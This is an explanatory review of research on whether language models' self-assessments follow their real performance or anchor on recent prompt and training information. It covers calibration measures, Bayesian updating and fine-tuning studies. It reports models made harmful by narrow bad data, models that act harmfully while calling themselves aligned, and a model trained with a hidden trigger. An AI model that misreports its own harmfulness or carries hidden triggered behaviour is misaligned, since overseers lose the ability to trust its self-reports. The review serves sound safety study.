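# Do AI systems' self-assessments follow their actual performance or the last information they were shown?

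## The claim, and what a justified change of self-rating would look like

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. When asked how likely it is to solve a programming task, whether its last answer was right, or how harmful it is, it will usually give a number or pick an option. This answer is a self-assessment, or self-rating. Its actual performance is what it does when somebody tests it and scores the results without regard to what it said about itself. People who build and deploy these systems would like to use self-ratings in place of tests, because ratings are much easier to get. An agent that can predict which tasks it will fail can turn them down, and a model that reports that it is becoming harmful gives its developers a warning. Both uses fail if the rating follows something other than performance. A sceptical claim about self-assessment is that the rating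 repeats the last information that reached the model, through its prompt or its training.

Suppose a developer asks a model what share of a certain kind of Python task it expects to solve, and the model answers 0.70. The developer then pastes a test report into the conversation showing that the model passed two of ten such tasks. Asked again, the model answers 0.53. This drop alone doesn't show whether the model has learned something about itself or is parroting the report. The model would lower its rating if it weighed the report against existing information about its ability, but also if its answers simply drifted towards any low number in the prompt. In the second case, the rating would have dropped just as far if the ten results had been made up or were not its own.

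A system recalibrates when it changes its self-rating in the direction and by the amount that the evidence about its performance warrants. It anchors when its rating moves towards a value it has been shown, regardless of how good that value is as evidence. The fall from 0.70 to 0.53 could reflect either. Telling them apart requires a standard for how far the rating should have fallen, and a way of changing the report that would affect one kind of rater but not the other.

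### A claim about prompts and a claim about training

In the prompt version of the claim, a model's self-rating follows the most recent information about its ability in the context, which is all the text the model can see when it answers, including earlier turns and its own earlier output. That information could be a test report, a user's complaint, or a rating the model gave two turns ago. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so unless the new text helps with the task, the model is about as good at Python after reading a test report as before. When its ability stays the same, a change in the rating is justified only if the text gives the model better information about that ability.

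The training version of the claim concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may also change performance, and a self-rating that changed with performance would be justified. The claim is that the rating follows the content of the latest training data instead of the behaviour that the training produced. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a case in which self-ratings did not match behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, which made the models harmful far beyond trivia (an effect called emergent misalignment). Then they trained the same models on the right answers. Averaged over the three sizes, the twice-trained models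 rated their own harmfulness at 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their measured harmfulness was 0.43.

The self-rating appears to have changed back with the training data while the behaviour did not, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The largest model's measured harmfulness had come back to 0.18, so only the two smaller models show the gap. The two scales are also built differently. The harmfulness score kept only the worst of ten answers to each provocative prompt, whereas the self-rating averaged several question formats, so 0.14 on one need not mean the same as 0.14 on the other. Vaugrante and colleagues read the general parallel between rating and behaviour as self-awareness, but they grant that a model trained on bad data may simply learn to describe itself as bad.

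Evidence for the prompt version of the claim is weak evidence for the training version, and vice versa. An experimenter can test the prompt version by deleting a line and asking again, but can't undo training that way. "Latest" also means the last few hundred words in the prompt version and the last few thousand training examples in the training version.

### Anchoring and recency

The phrase "the last information it was shown" combines two effects that psychologists distinguish. Anchoring, as studied since Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work of 1974, is a pull towards a *first* value. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) applies two classic formats for testing people to models. In the two-step format, the experimenter asks whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then asks for the number. In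 the one-step format, an irrelevant figure precedes the question. For example, the experimenter says that a slot machine stopped on 114, and then asks how much a pelican weighs in kilograms.

For the two-step format there is a standard measure, the anchor index. The experimenter asks the question many times after a high anchor and many times after a low one, and computes

anchor index = | (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor) |.

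An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. If a model rates its coding ability at 65 after the question "higher or lower than 90?" and at 41 after "higher or lower than 30?", the index is (65 − 41)/(90 − 30), or 0.4. Huang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range for people.

A recency effect is extra weight on the latest item because it came last. An experiment with only one report in the prompt cannot separate recency from anchoring, because that report is both first and last. Two reports can separate them. Suppose the prompt contains a report of eight passes in ten, followed by a report of two in ten. A rater anchored in the classical way stays near the first figure, while a recency-driven rater ends near the second. Swapping the reports swaps their answers, but a rater that simply counted the passes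 would give the same answer in either order. Anchoring in the wide sense is a pull towards any displayed value, regardless of its position, so it concerns whether that value deserves weight, while recency concerns how position affects the weight.

### What models rate, and how to score the ratings

In-advance confidence is a stated probability of success before a model attempts a task, while after-the-fact confidence is a probability that an answer it has already given is correct. The difference matters for anchoring because, after the fact, the model's own answer is in the context and can influence the rating. Verbal confidence is what the model states when asked, while log-probability confidence is what a researcher reads from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, such as "true" and "false". Verbal ratings are coarse. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani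 and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 75 per cent of ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three values. A model that uses so few values may have no convenient way to express a small, justified change in confidence.

Ratings of character cannot be calibrated in the strict sense, which requires stated probabilities to match observed rates, because they are not probabilities of anything. Vaugrante and colleagues asked models whether they were good or evil, trusted or feared, using forced choices, agreement scales and plain numbers. An answer such as "0.14 evil" has no corresponding success rate, though researchers can still test whether such ratings rise and fall with measured behaviour.

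When self-ratings are probabilities of success, two properties need separate scores. For example, a model might rate ten tasks at 0.9 and pass six of them, and rate ten others at 0.5 and pass four. Calibration error is the average gap between each group's rating and its success rate. The gaps here are 0.3 and 0.1, so the error is 0.2. The model is also overconfident by 0.2, since its mean rating is 0.7 and it passes half the tasks.

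Discrimination is a system's ability to rate the tasks it passes higher than the tasks it fails. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly drawn passed task has a higher rating than a randomly drawn failed one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten passes and ten failures make 100 pairs of one passed and one failed task. The passed task has the higher rating in 36 pairs and the ratings tie in 48, so AUROC is (36 + 24)/100 = 0.60.

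Now let the model become more modest. It may subtract 0.2 from every rating, or give up on telling tasks apart and rate everything at 0.5:

| Ratings for the two groups | Mean rating minus success rate | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The rater in the bottom row is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings give no information about which tasks it will fail. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between rating and outcome (lower is better), combines calibration with the ability to separate successes from failures, and it is the same for the second and third rows.

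Experiments with real models also show that the overall level of confidence can improve more than the ability to sort right answers from wrong ones. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that putting more worked examples in the prompt helped models judge their own answers mainly by improving calibration, and did much less for AUROC, which measures sorting. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. A predictor trained only on trivia sorted arithmetic problems very well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score on them was a mediocre 0.19. With arithmetic and other tasks in the training set, AUROC rose slightly to 0.99 and the Brier score fell to 0.04, so the first predictor's main fault was its overall level of confidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) report the same split in *Do Large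 Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, where models saw their own failures and those that profited did so mostly by accepting fewer tasks.

A lower average self-rating after the developer's report may therefore be a real improvement even if the system has learned nothing new about particular tasks. "Two in ten" gives only an overall success rate. If the report also listed the tasks, and all eight failures involved, say, network code, the system would be justified in lowering its self-rating steeply for network code and perhaps not at all for the rest.

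Liu and colleagues point out that AUROC reflects task performance as well as the quality of self-monitoring, so a model's AUROC can change because the model got better at the tasks. They favour measures from signal detection theory that correct for this, such as the M-ratio, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it could separate them given the model's skill. The correction matters most for the training version of the claim, where skill changes between ratings. However, it is hard to apply to open-ended answers, and most of the literature uses AUROC.

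### What models know about themselves to begin with

It would be easy to accept that a model's self-rating merely repeats what the prompt suggests if such ratings contained no information about performance. Early results pointed that way. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no".

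Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They also had a model answer an open question, showed it its own answer, and measured the probability it gave to "true". Answers that scored above one half were correct much more often than the model's answers overall. The researchers then sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were correct from the question alone. On new trivia questions, its predictions separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. On a word-completion task it had not trained on, the AUROC was 0.61 and calibration was very poor.

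The "Mostly" in the title "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" overstates the result, and "partly" would be more accurate. The predictor may also have learned how hard a question is in general, rather than only whether this model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues checked this by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own performance than the other's, but the effect was small.

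One of their results bears directly on the prompt version of the claim. The model's predicted chance of success rose when the researchers added a relevant source document to the context, or a useful hint to a maths problem. The prediction also responded sensibly to misleading hints. These ratings followed the latest text in the prompt, and the changes were justified because the text changed what the model could do.

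Three years and several model generations later, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how confident they were that they could solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve a task in its hidden reasoning before predicting the result. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. In a 2026 survey of the field, Liu and colleagues described this ability as weak to moderate in general. So models usually have a starting estimate to combine with new evidence, and that estimate is too high on average but somewhat informative about particular tasks.

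### How far a rating should move

Bayes' rule gives the standard for combining a starting estimate with evidence. In the simplest case a model has some fixed, unknown chance of passing a task of a given kind, and each result is independent of the others, like flips of a biased coin. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, use exactly this set-up. One expresses prior knowledge as two numbers, α and β, which behave like counts of earlier successes and failures (formally, the parameters of a Beta distribution). After *k* successes in *n* new trials, *k* goes on top of α and *n* − *k* on top of β, and the best single estimate is

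(α + k) / (α + β + n).

Suppose a model's prior is equivalent to evidence from 20 tasks, 14 of them successes, so it rates itself 14/20, or 0.70. It then sees a report of two successes and eight failures on ten more tasks. The justified rating is now 16/30, or 0.53. A model that copied the report would rate itself 0.20, while one that ignored it would stay at 0.70. The justified rating is a weighted average of 0.20 and 0.70, with two thirds of the weight on the prior because it rests on twice as many tasks as the report.

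The developer's model also answered 0.53, which seems to settle the matter in its favour. It does not. An anchored rater that travels a third of the way towards any number it sees will land on 0.53 as well. Such raters come apart only when the report changes:

| Rater | 2 passes in 10, passes first | Same results, passes last | Same report, declared invented | 20 passes in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
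| Ideal, prior worth 20 tasks | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Copies the report | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ignores the report | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Anchored, goes a third of the way | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Recency-driven, counts older results less | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.70 | depends on the last few |

Reversing the order of the record doesn't change the counts, so the ideal rating stays the same, while the recency-driven rating nearly doubles. If the raters are told that the report was invented, the ideal rater returns to 0.70, the rating it would have given without seeing the report, but the anchored rater stays at 0.53. Multiplying the record by ten gives the ideal rater far more reason to change its rating, but doesn't affect the anchored rater, which responds only to the displayed proportion, still 20 per cent. A crossed design, which varies these features independently,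 can distinguish between all the rows of the table.

The anchor index needs the same care, because a good rater's index is zero only when the number shown carries no information. If a report of eight in ten replaces the report of two in ten, the ideal rating rises from 0.53 to 0.73. Treating the two proportions as anchors gives an index of 0.20/0.60, or 0.33, which is not far below the human range for anchoring.

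The benchmark is hard to apply because a rating of 0.70 does not show how many tasks stand behind it. If the prior is worth only five tasks, a report of two passes in ten justifies a drop to 0.37; if it is worth two hundred, the same report justifies a drop only to 0.68. A critic who calls a model suggestible for falling to 0.37 is therefore assuming that its prior is worth more than five tasks. Testing for consistency partly solves this problem. A model that drops to 0.37 after two passes in ten has behaved as if its prior were worth five tasks, so it should drop from 0.70 to about 0.22 if it is instead shown twenty passes in a hundred. If it gives 0.37 again, no single prior explains both ratings.

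The justified rating also depends on how relevant the new results are. If the ten tasks only loosely resembled the ones in question, so that each result counted as half, the justified rating would be 15/25, or 0.60. A surprising report can justify a larger change. A model that truly passes 70 per cent of such tasks would pass two or fewer in about one of every 600 sets of ten. After such a result, a sensible rater might wonder whether these tasks are harder than the old ones or the model itself has changed. In either case, the old record deserves less weight.

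That last thought is the legitimate reason to give recent results more weight. Gupta and colleagues model this with a discount factor γ, multiplying both α and β by γ before each new result. With γ = 1 all evidence counts equally; the recency-driven row in the table uses γ = 0.8. When they fitted γ to eight open-weight models predicting coin flips, the values ran from 0.31 to 0.91. At 0.31, flips before the last two or three carry almost no weight. But the coin's bias changed halfway through that experiment, from 75 per cent heads to 25, so some discounting of earlier flips was correct. For a self-rating, discounting is justified if the model itself has changed. That normally doesn't happen within a conversation, but fine-tuning may well change the model enough to make its earlier record out of date.

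The evidence on whether models can update this way at all comes from tests with coin flips and hypotheses, not self-ratings. In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues showed seven open-weight models a hundred coin flips, one per turn. The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to the middle, and larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1 while the correct estimate was still moderate. In a test from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for automated scientific discovery, a model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis saw 25 facts for it and 25 against. Its belief fell to 0.51, where a formal update gave 0.74. This resembles a rater that copies the record, but one should be careful about applying the result to self-ratings, because balanced evidence about a true-or-false hypothesis cancels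 out and should leave the prior unchanged, whereas 25 passes and 25 failures are good evidence that a success rate is near one half. After seeing that record, the model with 14 earlier successes in 20 should lower its self-rating to 39/70, or 0.56.

The form of the evidence also matters. Gupta and colleagues told models how often a coin landed heads, and models without instruction training largely disregarded the stated percentage and kept putting the chance of heads at roughly 60 to 80 per cent. They did change their estimates when shown lists of actual flips. This is close to the opposite of anchoring on a displayed number, and it suggests that telling a model it "passed 20 per cent" may affect its self-rating quite differently from showing it a list of ten results, even though an ideal rater who knew the number of tasks would treat the two alike.

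By late 2026, inability to do the arithmetic is no longer a good general explanation for poor updating. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented protein classes, a stated prior and the exact probabilities of each measurement. Models updated badly without reasoning, but with it, recent ones came close to the exact answer in simple cases, and one that could run code handled cases with no closed-form solution. These prompts stated the prior, however, whereas a model assessing its own Python ability isn't told how many tasks its existing opinion is based on.

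When they checked consistency by asking for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of check. Within one conversation, the stronger models were nearly always consistent. If an experimenter measures the "before" rating in one chat and the "after" rating in another, the two may therefore not be comparable. Asking for both in the same chat solves this problem, but it leaves the first rating in the context, where it can anchor the second.

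In the training version, there is no report to count, and the justified self-rating is the model's tested success rate after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning lowered that rate from 0.70 to 0.40, a self-rating that stayed at 0.70 would be wrong. Whether in a conversation or after training, the error is changing the self-rating by more or less than the evidence or the changed behaviour warrants.

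## Experiments that retrain a model and ask it to rate itself again

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models can describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning, even when the training data never describes those habits. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the Betley team's experiments on open-weight models. They trained one model to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards and another to write insecure code. They trained others to play a word game in which they had to get the opponent to say a secret word without saying it themselves. They then asked the models about themselves, using questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and asking for a risk score from 0 to 100. The gambling model's answers matched its training every time, the coding model's 85 per cent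 of the time, and the word-game models' 56 or 66 per cent of the time, depending on the secret word.

These experiments concern whether a model's self-assessments follow the last information it was trained on, because the prompt contains no record of what the model has done. They rule out the simplest version of that claim, which is that the model repeats a description of itself from its training data. The data contained gambles and flawed programs but no sentence calling the model reckless or careless, so a model that says "The code I write is insecure", an example from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), can't have copied that description from it.

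The model may still have arrived at the description without observing itself in any meaningful sense. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning often amounts to adding the same set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity whatever the input. The vector pushes the model towards a general concept. If the concept is risk, the model becomes more likely to gamble and to answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Bozoukov and colleagues confirmed this for the coding and word-game models, where a single vector reproduced nearly all of the self-descriptions. On this explanation, the self-description is accurate because it has the same cause as the behaviour, and it will stay accurate only while that cause controls both.

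One round of training can't show whether a model's self-rating follows its behaviour or the latest training data, because the two agree after one round. For example, a model just trained on insecure code writes insecure code. A second round on the opposite kind of data may make the model's behaviour differ from the data it saw last.

### Bad data followed by corrections

Vaugrante and colleagues ran two such rounds on three sizes of GPT-4.1. Besides the wrong and then right trivia answers, they used a second pair of datasets, in which 6,000 programming tasks came first with insecure code and then with secure code. They measured harmfulness with 320 prompts meant to provoke stereotypes, insults, dangerous advice and the like. GPT-4.1 itself served as the judge and scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the scores to 0 to 1.

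Three of the self-rating formats were forced choices, plain numbers and agreement scales. In the fourth, the most indirect, the researchers told the model that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents always answer in German, then asked an unrelated question and took the language of the reply as the rating. They swapped the languages and the order of the options to cancel out any preference for a particular language or position. The ratings still depended on the format, and the trivia models rated themselves much more harmful when they chose between words than when they gave a number.

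Before any fine-tuning, all three models had a measured harmfulness of 0.07 or 0.08 and rated their own at 0.06 or less. Their scores after each round were as follows:

| Model and training data | Measured, after bad data | Measured, after correction | Self-rated, after bad data | Self-rated, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, trivia | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
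| GPT-4.1 nano, trivia | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, code | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, code | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Across all 15 models, including the three originals, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both measures. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-ratings track a model's actual state, and they recommend asking models about themselves during and after fine-tuning to supplement behavioural tests.

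The correlation supports this less than it seems to. A rater that knew only each model's training history could rate the original models least harmful, the corrected models in the middle, and the models whose latest data were bad most harmful. On the published averages, those ratings would have a rank correlation of 0.77 with measured harmfulness, practically the same as the correlation for the models' own ratings. A rater that knew only whether the latest data were bad would reach 0.63. The models' ratings therefore probably reflect more than the last dataset, but the rest could come from earlier training rather than from knowledge of their behaviour.

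This design can't easily separate the two explanations because it changes the data and the behaviour together. Bad data made the models worse and good data mostly made them better, so self-ratings would rise after the first round and fall after the second whether they followed the latest training data or the model's actual behaviour. The two explanations predict different ratings only where the good data didn't correct the behaviour.

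Retraining largely failed to reduce harmfulness in the two smaller trivia models, but their self-ratings fell more sharply. Measured harmfulness fell by 0.08 in the mini model and 0.13 in nano, while self-rated harmfulness fell by 0.33 and 0.46. The sceptical claim predicts this difference, which accounts for the gap in the three-model averages, where measured harmfulness fell by 0.28 and self-rated harmfulness by 0.48.

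The code models, by contrast, suggest that self-ratings don't simply echo the latest training data. Training nano on secure code made no significant difference to its harmfulness, and it didn't rate itself as less harmful. If its self-rating had echoed the data, the rating should have fallen. The mini code model fits neither account. Its data were good and its behaviour improved, so both accounts predict a lower rating, but it rated itself as slightly more harmful. These two cases are weak evidence, though. Vaugrante and colleagues note that their code models often gave random answers or stray programming instructions, and in two of the four formats they scored an ambiguous answer as 0.5. Incoherent answers therefore move a model's self-rating towards the middle of the scale, whatever it "believes" about itself.

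Scoring by the worst of ten replies may also explain part of the gap in the trivia models, because it can hide a real improvement. Suppose bad data lead a model to give a harmful reply 30 per cent of the time, and a correction cuts this to 9 per cent. The chance that at least one of ten replies is harmful falls only from 97 to 61 per cent. A self-rating that described the model's typical reply would correctly fall by more than two thirds. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much of the gap this explains, but it could be a large part.

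Another measurement from the study makes the results even harder to interpret. The researchers gave the models hypothetical situations, including some where harm was a possible side effect, and asked which of two actions they would prefer. After the corrective trivia, nano picked the harmful option only 3 per cent of the time, although its worst replies to the provocative prompts still scored 0.60. The contrast may therefore be between picking from a short list, as the models also do when they rate themselves, and writing freely. Alternatively, asking a model what it would prefer may itself be asking for a self-report, in which case this result only repeats the first one.

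There is also reason to use human judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of what they wrote. For one trait close to helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples. If something similar holds for harmfulness, a model from the same family as the models under test would be a poor judge.

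### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

If self-ratings follow either a model's actual state or the latest data it was shown, then models that have just learned bad behaviour from bad data should all give themselves poor ratings. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model, on six datasets: risky financial advice, bad medical advice, extreme sports advice, insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice. They then gave each copy pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which it resembled more.

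The copies trained on finance, medicine and sports picked the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. The insecure-code, security and legal models picked the aligned description every time. Yet when the researchers drew ten replies to each of 350 provocative prompts, the insecure-code model gave at least one harmful reply to 65 per cent of the prompts, the security model to 97 per cent and the legal model to 92 per cent. The finance, medicine and sports models did so for 87 to 93 per cent. Weckauff and colleagues call models whose self-description fits their behaviour "coherent-persona" models, and those that behave harmfully while describing themselves as aligned "inverted-persona" models.

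Neither simple account fully explains why the security and financial models rate themselves differently. The two models are harmful at similar rates, so ratings that followed behaviour would be similar. Both had also just been trained on bad advice, so ratings that followed the latest training data would be similar too.

The insecure-code model might fairly call itself aligned, because a score of 65 per cent on a worst-of-ten measure is compatible with harm in only about one reply in ten. That defence of accurate self-ratings fails for the security model, whose score of 97 per cent requires harm in at least three replies in ten. The sceptical claim could be defended on the grounds that some bad data look more villainous than others. Training on reckless financial advice may well give a model a plainer signal that it is bad than training on subtly flawed programs does. But Weckauff and colleagues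 could not identify the property of the data that produces one type or the other, and without an independent measure of how villainous a dataset looks, this defence can fit any result.

The choice between two descriptions also exaggerates the division. On the four-format self-rating, the inverted-persona models rated their misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. So their self-ratings had moved in the right direction, but not enough to change their answer when they had to choose between two extremes. The medical and sports models rated themselves as less misaligned than their behaviour suggested.

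Weckauff and colleagues found the same division when they showed each model its own reply beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The financial model chose its own reply 99 per cent of the time when that reply was very harmful. The insecure-code model chose its own reply 97 per cent of the time when it was harmless and 14 per cent of the time when it was very harmful. The alternative always had the opposite character to the real reply, so a model that always picked the nicer text would produce nearly the same figures as the insecure-code model. The test is therefore better evidence of how the models see their character than of whether they can recognise their own output.

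Llama 3.1 70B models trained on the same six datasets split into the same two groups as the Qwen models. The financial (95 per cent), sports (81 per cent) and medical (76 per cent) models usually picked the misaligned description, while the code (99 per cent), security (90 per cent) and legal (86 per cent) models usually picked the aligned one.

A model can correctly call itself misaligned and still be bad at judging its individual replies. Weckauff and colleagues asked the Qwen models to predict, before answering, what harmfulness score a judge would give each reply. All six guessed too high for replies that turned out harmless and too low for replies that turned out harmful, and the coherent-persona models did no better than the others. Showing the models the finished reply helped only modestly. It also seems possible for a model to judge individual replies well and be wrong about itself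 in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training models to predict their own replies to single prompts did not improve their knowledge of their general tendencies.

### Ratings that change although the last dataset does not

Another experiment by Weckauff and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that self-ratings depend on more than the latest training. They first trained Qwen on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious and to have feelings, then trained it on the bad financial, medical or sports advice exactly as before. The resulting models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but their share of harmful replies hardly differed.

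The rating went up while the behaviour stayed the same, so this result doesn't support the accuracy of self-ratings. An earlier round of training had a lasting effect on what the models said about themselves and almost none on what they did. The researchers used one random seed throughout, so nobody knows how much the result would vary if they trained the same models again. The earlier round also consisted entirely of discussion of the assistant's own nature, which is the kind of data most likely to have such an effect, whereas training on an unrelated subject such as cooking recipes might have none.

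Reversing the order, so that the talk of consciousness came last, lowered both the share of harmful replies and the model's self-rated misalignment. The latest data contained no corrected advice, so the model wasn't repeating corrections when it rated itself as less misaligned. This is some of the better evidence that ratings and behaviour can improve together for a reason other than the content of the last dataset. But data in which the assistant denied being conscious reduced harmful replies about as much, and Weckauff and colleagues suspect that both datasets simply reminded the model of its ordinary role as an AI assistant.

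Another way to hold the data constant is to test a model at several points in a single training run. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a model to reply in French whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt, and tested it at five stages. They reasoned that if a self-report were a "dataset echo", it would appear as soon as the model had seen the data and then stay level. Instead, correct reports became more common as the model learned the behaviour. At the first two stages, when it had hardly learned the behaviour, the model gave correct reports on at most 8 per cent of the questions. Once it had largely learned the behaviour, it gave correct reports on more than half.

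This is a good idea for a test, but the result is weaker than it sounds, because an echo of the training data could also take time to appear. A model might need a hundred steps of training to pick up a description from its data, just as it needs a hundred steps to pick up the habit. The reports also came from a model to which Kutsyk and Zieliński had attached a small add-on, trained to make a model describe what it has learned. They also tested three models that misbehaved broadly after narrow training, one of them on wrong trivia answers. Without the add-on, none of the three gave any correct reports when asked open questions about its behaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues asked closed questions such as "harmless or harmful?" and found that training on similar trivia data changed the answers substantially, so a model may be able to choose the right label even if it can't produce that label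 in answer to an open question.

Kutsyk and Zieliński's add-on produced reports that went beyond the training examples. The trivia model's answers described a general tendency to say untrue things, and a language-model judge classed 420 of the 500 as correct and broad in this way. Independent raters who checked samples from this and the other misbehaving models agreed with only about 30 per cent of the "broad" labels. Even that lower figure is hard to explain as a paraphrase of trivia questions, but the kind of general push towards falsehood that Wang and colleagues describe would explain it easily.

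In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), by contrast, the self-reports lagged behind the behaviour. Between two stages in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, its task performance rose modestly to 0.92, while the faithfulness of its self-reports rose sharply to 0.83 without any explicit training in self-report. In the smaller trivia models of Vaugrante and colleagues, the self-rating recovered well before the behaviour. The order does not seem to be fixed, so a gap between rating and behaviour at one point in training may partly depend on when the researchers stopped.

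Engineers can also change a model without giving it new data. They often compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. *Anosognosia in LLMs (2026)* tested whether models notice this change, and found that they neither recognised it spontaneously nor inferred it from text they had written while compressed. This is unsurprising if the sceptical claim is right, because the models had no new content to repeat. However, the models had to say whether they had been compressed, not how well they performed. If compression had little effect on a model's abilities, an accurate self-rating should stay the same.

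### The persona explanation

Weckauff and colleagues interpret their coherent models using the persona selection model, a theory that Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah put forward in 2026. According to this theory, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character in its first, very large round of training, and later training selects one of them, normally a helpful assistant. Examples in which the assistant gives reckless advice are evidence that the assistant is malicious, so training on them shifts the model towards playing a malicious character. The model then answers as that character would, whether the question is about immigration, household chemicals or its own alignment. It can therefore correctly report that it is misaligned without having access to its own workings.

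This explanation covers both why a self-rating can change after training on data that never mention the model's character and why rating and behaviour usually change together. It also fits the corrected trivia models, if 800 right answers are enough to make a model describe itself as a decent assistant but not enough to remove the harmful habits from its open-ended replies. A self-rating produced this way depends on what the whole course of training has taught the model about the character it plays, so it is not a measurement of behaviour or a copy of the latest data, though recent data may influence it heavily.

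The inverted models are difficult for this theory to explain. The security model behaved at least as badly as the financial one, so the theory predicts that it would play the same kind of villain and describe itself as one. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. This mostly restates the finding. Characters who do harm and claim to be good are familiar too, and if the theory allows for them as well as for villains who admit what they are, it doesn't predict which self-rating a given dataset will produce.

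Weckauff and colleagues found some evidence in the models' internal activity that behaviour and self-description are separate. They averaged each model's activity while it wrote harmful replies and while it wrote harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activity that corresponds to harmful behaviour. They computed a second direction the same way, from answers in which the model rated itself as misaligned or aligned. The two directions were nearly orthogonal in every model, so a shift along one involves almost no shift along the other. A simple classifier that could detect harmful replies from internal activity did not reliably detect self-rated misalignment, nor did a classifier for self-rated misalignment reliably detect harmful replies.

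If behaviour and self-rating have separate internal representations, training could change one without the other, which would explain both the inverted models and the experiment with consciousness data. But near-orthogonality is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. The result is only a failure to find overlap. The researchers also took one direction from free-form replies to provocative prompts and the other from short answers to a questionnaire, tasks that differ in many ways unrelated to harm. Another problem is that the two directions were just as orthogonal in the coherent models, whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour.

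Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, doubt that training on bad data gives a model a coherent new character. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Seed-OSS-36B on several narrow datasets that produce emergent misalignment, then asked the original and retrained models "Who are you?" a hundred times each. The original models gave essentially one or two different answers. Most of the retrained models gave dozens, and often failed to name their real developer. Nearly all of the retrained models also dropped to about chance at telling their own summaries of news articles from another model's. Tagade and colleagues conclude that the training breaks up the helpful assistant character without replacing it with a malicious one. This conclusion fits poorly with the results for Weckauff's financial model, which picked the misaligned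 description very consistently, although a model could perhaps give inconsistent answers about its name and developer and still describe its morals consistently.

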